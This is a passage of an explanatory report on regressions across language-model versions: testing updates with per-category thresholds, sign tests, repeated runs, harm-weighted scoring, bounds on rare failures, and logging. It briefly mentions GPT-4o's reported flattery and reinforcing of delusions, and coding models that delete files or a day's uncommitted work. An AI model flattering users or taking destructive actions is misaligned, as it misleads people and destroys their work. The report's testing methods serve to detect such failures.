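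The maintainers of a conventional software library can fix a security hole in an old version by changing a few lines and leaving the rest of the code alone. A provider can't correct a language model so narrowly, because further training on one kind of request also shifts the answers to others. It can instead add a classifier or a line to the system prompt. Anthropic has a good reason to leave classifiers out of its promise, because if someone discovers a prompt that gets several Claude models to write malware, it can block that prompt for all of them in a day. However, this also lets it block harmless requests that worked the day before.

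Users like some faults. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* cites a critic named Terre, who thought GPT-4o's training had made it especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. Terre argued that users campaigned to save the model because it had become so good at pleasing them. This argument is inconclusive, since users of a model without that fault might campaign just as hard, but it shows why a provider may not want to keep every old version on sale. Users could become similarly loyal to a coding model that never questions a bad design.

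Even a model version with no faults becomes outdated. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge ends in February 2026, so if a library renames a function after that date, Sol will keep writing the old name unless the harness gives it the new documentation. A program that uses a fixed model to write code for changing libraries may therefore get worse results each year, even though the model has not changed.

### Keeping the weights

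A developer who keeps a copy of an open-weight model's files can continue using the model after a provider retires it. If another company hosts the model, the copy is only a fallback for when that company withdraws it. Snowflake withdrew OpenAI's two open-weight models, with 120 billion and 20 billion weights, on the same day as Claude Opus 4. Customers using any of these models had to change their code, but those using the open models could run the same weights elsewhere.

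Running a large model is expensive. At 16 bits each, 120 billion weights take up 240 gigabytes, more than most single chips can hold, and the server needs more memory for the text it is processing. Storing each weight in four bits reduces this to 60 gigabytes but can change the model's answers if the developers did not train it to work with four-bit weights. A small team also pays for its chips while its model sits idle at night, just as a provider pays for chips running an unpopular model.

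The weights alone don't determine the behaviour. To reproduce last year's answers, the team would also have to keep:

- the version of the serving program, its settings and the libraries it depends on
- the template that turns a conversation and its tool definitions into the text the model reads
- the harness and its system prompt
- the type of chip and, for exact repetition, the way the server groups requests, since both affect rounding

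An error in the serving program can do as much damage as a bad release. The vLLM bug that made Gemma 3 less accurate affected people who had the correct weights on their own machines. They could compare the output with a reference program, return to an earlier version of vLLM or read the code, none of which Anthropic's customers could do in August 2025. But a team that never updates its serving program also keeps that program's security holes, so it has to decide which changes to accept, as a provider does.

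Using an open model instead also means giving up some capability. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put open models about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap hardly matters for a job that an open model already does well, such as converting error logs into a fixed format. It matters more for long coding jobs, where programmers have tended to want the newest hosted model despite its faults.

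## Testing an update before relying on it

A team that builds on a hosted model will eventually have to move to a newer version, because the provider will withdraw the old one. Until then the team can usually choose when to switch, and can test the new version first. In April 2026 Chishti and colleagues proposed a procedure for such testing in *Test Before You Deploy*. They argue that a team can't judge from a provider's benchmarks whether its own software will keep working, so it has to define for itself what counts as working.

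### Contracts, risk categories and gates

The team first writes down, in testable terms, what the model must do for the software to work. Chishti and colleagues call this a production contract. The team then groups its test prompts by the kind of trouble a failure would cause and sets a threshold for each group. Chishti and colleagues use the example of an assistant that writes code for servers.

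| Category | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Code that uses a database** | Run the code against test cases | More than 95% pass, and certain tests must always pass |
| **Structured data** | Check that the JSON follows the required format | 100% |
| **Security** | Run standard security checks on the code | No violations |

Next, the team runs each prompt several times on the new version and saves the results with the prompt, model name and time. It calculates a separate score for each category. If any score misses its threshold, the team does not switch until someone has reviewed the failures. The team might rewrite a prompt, change the workflow or use a fallback model, and then run the tests again.

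An overall score could hide a regression. Suppose a new version solves 97 of 100 database tasks, up from 90, but formats only 16 of 20 JSON answers correctly, down from 20. The total rises from 110 to 113, yet a program that reads the JSON would now fail on one answer in five.

Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial with 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output. Database and authentication functions stayed stable across the Claude models, while JSON tasks changed most. For instance, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 wrote code that raised different types of exception (a signal that something has gone wrong), which could stop a program written to catch only the old type. The trial shows that sorting tests by risk can expose such changes, but not that teams that require updates to pass these tests have fewer failures in practice.

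The researchers chose their thresholds by intuition, and a score can easily land on the wrong side of a threshold by chance. With 100 database tests, a version with a true success rate of 96% would miss the "more than 95%" threshold in about 37% of trials, and one with a true rate of 93% would meet it in about 16%.

A team can test an update before relying on it only if the team controls when the update takes effect. It can delay moving from one named version to another, but the provider can still change the servers behind a name already in use. To notice that kind of change, the team has to repeat the tests regularly, even when no new version has come out.

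### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

*GPT-5.5 Migration Cookbook* (2026), a guide for Codex users, recommends running five to ten representative tasks before making a new model the default. This should reveal a change that affects most tasks. But if an update breaks one task in 20, ten randomly chosen tasks have a 60% chance of including none of the broken ones. With 60 tasks, the chance falls to about 5%.

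It is best to run both versions in the same week, with the same harness and settings. If the old version's score dates from months earlier, any difference could come from later changes to the harness or the servers. Suppose a team does this with 200 tasks and gets the following results.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 130 | 10 |
| **Old version wrong** | 16 | 44 |

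The new version gains 16 tasks and loses 10, so accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. An exact sign test shows whether chance could easily produce that gain. It ignores the 174 tasks on which the versions had the same result, because those favour neither. If the two versions were equally good, each of the other 26 tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10, in either direction, is:

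*p* = 2 × [C(26,16) + C(26,17) + … + C(26,26)] ÷ 2²⁶ ≈ 0.33

Here C(26,16) is the number of ways to choose which 16 of the 26 tasks are gains. Two equally good versions would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the team can't conclude either that the new version is better or that the two are equally good. To meet the usual standard of *p* below 0.05, it would have needed 19 gains and seven losses, or the same 16-to-10 ratio of gains to losses in a test four times as large.

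The ten losses may still matter, so someone should read the failed answers as well as count them. If six of them involve changing the structure of a database, a team that does this every day may have good reason to delay the update, whatever the net result.

### Repeated runs

Some of the ten losses may just be bad luck. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, gives a model five attempts at each. With the Codex harness, GPT-5.5 built the CompCert compiler in all five attempts, but found the best chess move in three and recovered a damaged database in one. If its true success rate on the chess task is 60%, two single runs of the same version would show a pass and then a failure 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), which would look like a loss.

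To check a loss, the team can rerun the task, perhaps 20 times on each version. It should leave out the original results, since it chose the task because the old version had succeeded and the new one had failed. If the old version then succeeds 18 times and the new one 9 times, the loss is probably real. The three to five runs that Chishti and colleagues used are enough to show that answers vary, but a version whose success rate on a task had fallen from 100% to 80% would still pass five runs in a row about a third of the time.

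Repeating tasks does not replace having a wide range of them. Five runs of 40 tasks produce 200 results, but they cover only 40 different tasks.

### Weighting failures by harm

The sign test counts a misplaced bracket and a deleted folder as one loss each. A team can instead estimate how much time each result would save or lose. Suppose each of the 16 gains saves a programmer half an hour, for a total of eight hours. Nine of the ten losses take half an hour each to fix, and in the tenth the model deletes a day's uncommitted work, or eight hours. The losses then total 12.5 hours, so the version that solves more tasks loses more time than it saves.

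Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a coding benchmark that gives some failures more weight. Open-source maintainers write the criteria for each task, and a solution's score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, so a model can't make up for a serious fault with tidy code elsewhere. But doing nothing presumably also scores zero, so a team that wants to measure destructive actions should allow negative scores.

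The choice of tasks and criteria can also change which model scores higher. On the previous version of Cognition's benchmark, SWE-2 scored 50.0% and Grok 4.7 scored 47.6%. On the new version, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, SWE-2 fell to 23.9% and Grok 4.7 to 28.6%. A team whose work resembles neither benchmark would learn more from testing the models on its own tasks.

### Destructive actions that are too rare to test for

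Testing is poor at detecting very rare failures, even very harmful ones. If a model deletes files in a share *r* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no deletions in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives the highest deletion rate compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence. For 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%. The table shows how many clean runs it takes to rule out lower rates, and what each rate would mean for a company with 500 sessions a day.

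| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Deletions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | About 300 | Five a day |
| **1 in 1,000** | About 3,000 | One every two days |
| **1 in 10,000** | About 30,000 | One every 20 days |

If each run took ten minutes, 30,000 runs would take 5,000 hours of machine time. Comparing two versions would take even longer, because a tester would need more than 200,000 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had doubled a failure's rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

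The limit also applies only to work like that in the test. Three hundred runs of one safe task are almost no evidence of how often a model will fail when cleaning up temporary folders. A tester can make failures more common by planting data that the model might overwrite, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If one version fails in 12% of runs and the other in 17%, as in that test, about 800 runs of each would usually be enough to show a difference.

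Permissions, sandboxes and backups limit the damage from harmful commands, no matter how often the model issues them. Backups protect the files that the model must be able to change, as long as it can't delete the backups too. But a backup can't undo actions such as sending emails to customers, so a person may have to approve each of these.

### Sending risky tasks back to the old version

When an update improves results on most tasks but worsens them on a few, a team might want to use the new version for most requests and the old one for those at risk. Sheng and Lu tried this with open models. They ranked the tasks in a test by their estimated risk of a negative flip and gave the riskiest 10% to the old version. They estimated the risk from the new model's confidence in its answer in one set of trials, and from a comparison of the probabilities the two versions assign to the same text in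 the other.

| Update and test | Negative flips repaired, using confidence | Negative flips repaired, comparing versions | Change in accuracy, comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics** | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| **Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, basic Python exercises** | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| **Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, short Python functions** | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

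Choosing tasks at random would have repaired about 10% of the flips, so most of these signals contained useful information. But the old version also gets some tasks wrong that the new one would have got right. In the Llama trial, the figures imply that the old version repaired eight answers and spoiled eight others. Only the Gemma trial showed a clear net gain, of about three problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, and warn that anyone using the method would have to calibrate it on separate data.

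The signals are weaker in real use because nobody knows in advance which tasks the old version would get right. Sheng and Lu measured how well the new model's confidence picked out flips on a set of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old version had answered correctly, but only 0.59 to 0.63 on all the questions. This is probably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that neither version can answer, and sending those to the old version doesn't help.

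The method is even less suitable for hosted models, because most of the signals need internal values that providers do not expose. Comparing versions also means running both, which adds cost and delay, and is possible only while the provider still offers the old one. A more practical option is to divide the work by type. If a team's tests show that a new version often produces malformed JSON, the team can keep the JSON jobs on the old version for a few months while it rewrites the prompts.

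### Reasoning that stopped at 516 tokens

Users can also check the logs of their ordinary work for changes. In late June 2026, a programmer called vguptaa45 reported in *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering* that the token counts recorded by Codex showed GPT-5.5 using exactly 516 reasoning tokens far more often than one would expect, with smaller spikes around 1,034 and 1,552.

According to *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens*, an article about the report, vguptaa45 examined 390,195 responses from 865 sessions with several models. In 3,363 of those responses, the reasoning was exactly 516 tokens long.

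| Model | Reported rate of stopping at exactly 516 |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.34% |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | 0.0% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 19.8% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 44.0% |

The article's rates of 44.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.3% for all the other models together must be shares of a smaller group than all responses, perhaps only those with at least 516 reasoning tokens. The 3,363 cases make up only 0.86% of all responses, and an overall rate can't be lower than both of the rates it combines. The 44% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 cut its reasoning short in nearly half its answers.

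The article also reports that the problem grew from 0.11% in February to 53.30% in May, before falling to 35.84% in June. But OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 only on 23 April (一色, 2026, *GPT-5.5は最高性能ではないのに、なぜエンジニアが熱狂？*), so the February and March figures must come from other models, and much of the rise may reflect vguptaa45's move to a newer model.

OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-5.5* that the model needed significantly fewer tokens than its predecessor for the same Codex tasks. This could lower the average, but it doesn't obviously explain the spikes, where many responses stop at the same number of tokens. The three spikes are 518 tokens apart and close to multiples of 512, a common block size in software. This suggests that something in the service limits or divides the reasoning, though it doesn't show what.

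There is also some evidence that the short responses were worse. Another user, nsingh2, ran one hard problem ten times. Four runs stopped at exactly 516 tokens and gave wrong answers, while the other six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and gave correct ones. If reasoning length were unrelated to correctness, the four wrong answers would all fall in the four short runs only once in 210 times. However, this was a single problem, and the result doesn't show whether OpenAI's system cut the reasoning off or the model stopped too soon.

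Some users suspected that the service assigned a small reasoning budget to tasks it classified as easy, and said that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt helped. The article presents this explanation as correct but gives no measurements of the effect. It also overstates the problem by calling the failure invisible to benchmarks. A benchmark would have marked nsingh2's four wrong answers as wrong, though it would not have shown what they had in common. vguptaa45 did not claim to have proved any hidden truncation, and OpenAI had published no conclusion about the cause by 9 July.

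An audit can go further when the fault is in the harness. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examined 3,808 Codex sessions and found that the 52 that used "goal mode" accounted for half of the input tokens. In this mode, Codex restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, even when it was only waiting for another program to finish. Each check made the model reread the conversation, which could be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Relux Works, a software company, could match the logs to the behaviour of a program on its own computers, while vguptaa45 could not do the same with OpenAI's servers.

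Even the logs may be incomplete or wrong. A user complained in *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* that Codex had stopped supplying summaries of the model's reasoning on 9 July, though the API still returned them. Without the summaries, it would be harder to work out why a response had stopped at 516 reasoning tokens. Another user, on OpenAI's developer forum, examined 22,922 calls and concluded that the token counts for GPT-5.6 were about nine times too high because the service counted the same reasoning repeatedly. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this, but if it is right, a sudden rise in logged tokens could be a counting error.

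### What to record

A team can't reconstruct most of a request's settings later, so it has to save them when it sends the request. Each item below would have helped users identify at least one of the changes since 2025.

| Record | Example of a change it could help to identify |
|---|---|
| **Model name, both requested and returned** | OpenAI's rerouting of some requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 |
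| **Harness version** | The Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning |
| **Reasoning effort** | Claude Code's lower default in March 2026 |
| **Prompts, including any visible system prompt** | The word limits in Claude Code in April 2026 |
| **Tool definitions** | The invented fields in calls to Pi's edit tool |
| **Date, time and cloud platform** | The serving faults of August 2025 |

A team should record the effort setting as well as the model name, since OpenAI's sample API requests set them in separate fields. It should also save the model's answers, its tool calls and the test results, so that it can re-examine an old failure when it suspects a new cause. These records will contain private code and sometimes passwords, so they need the same protection as the code.

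Logging has to begin before the update. The log analysis behind Laurenzo's complaint could show that file reads had fallen because Claude Code had been saving sessions since January.
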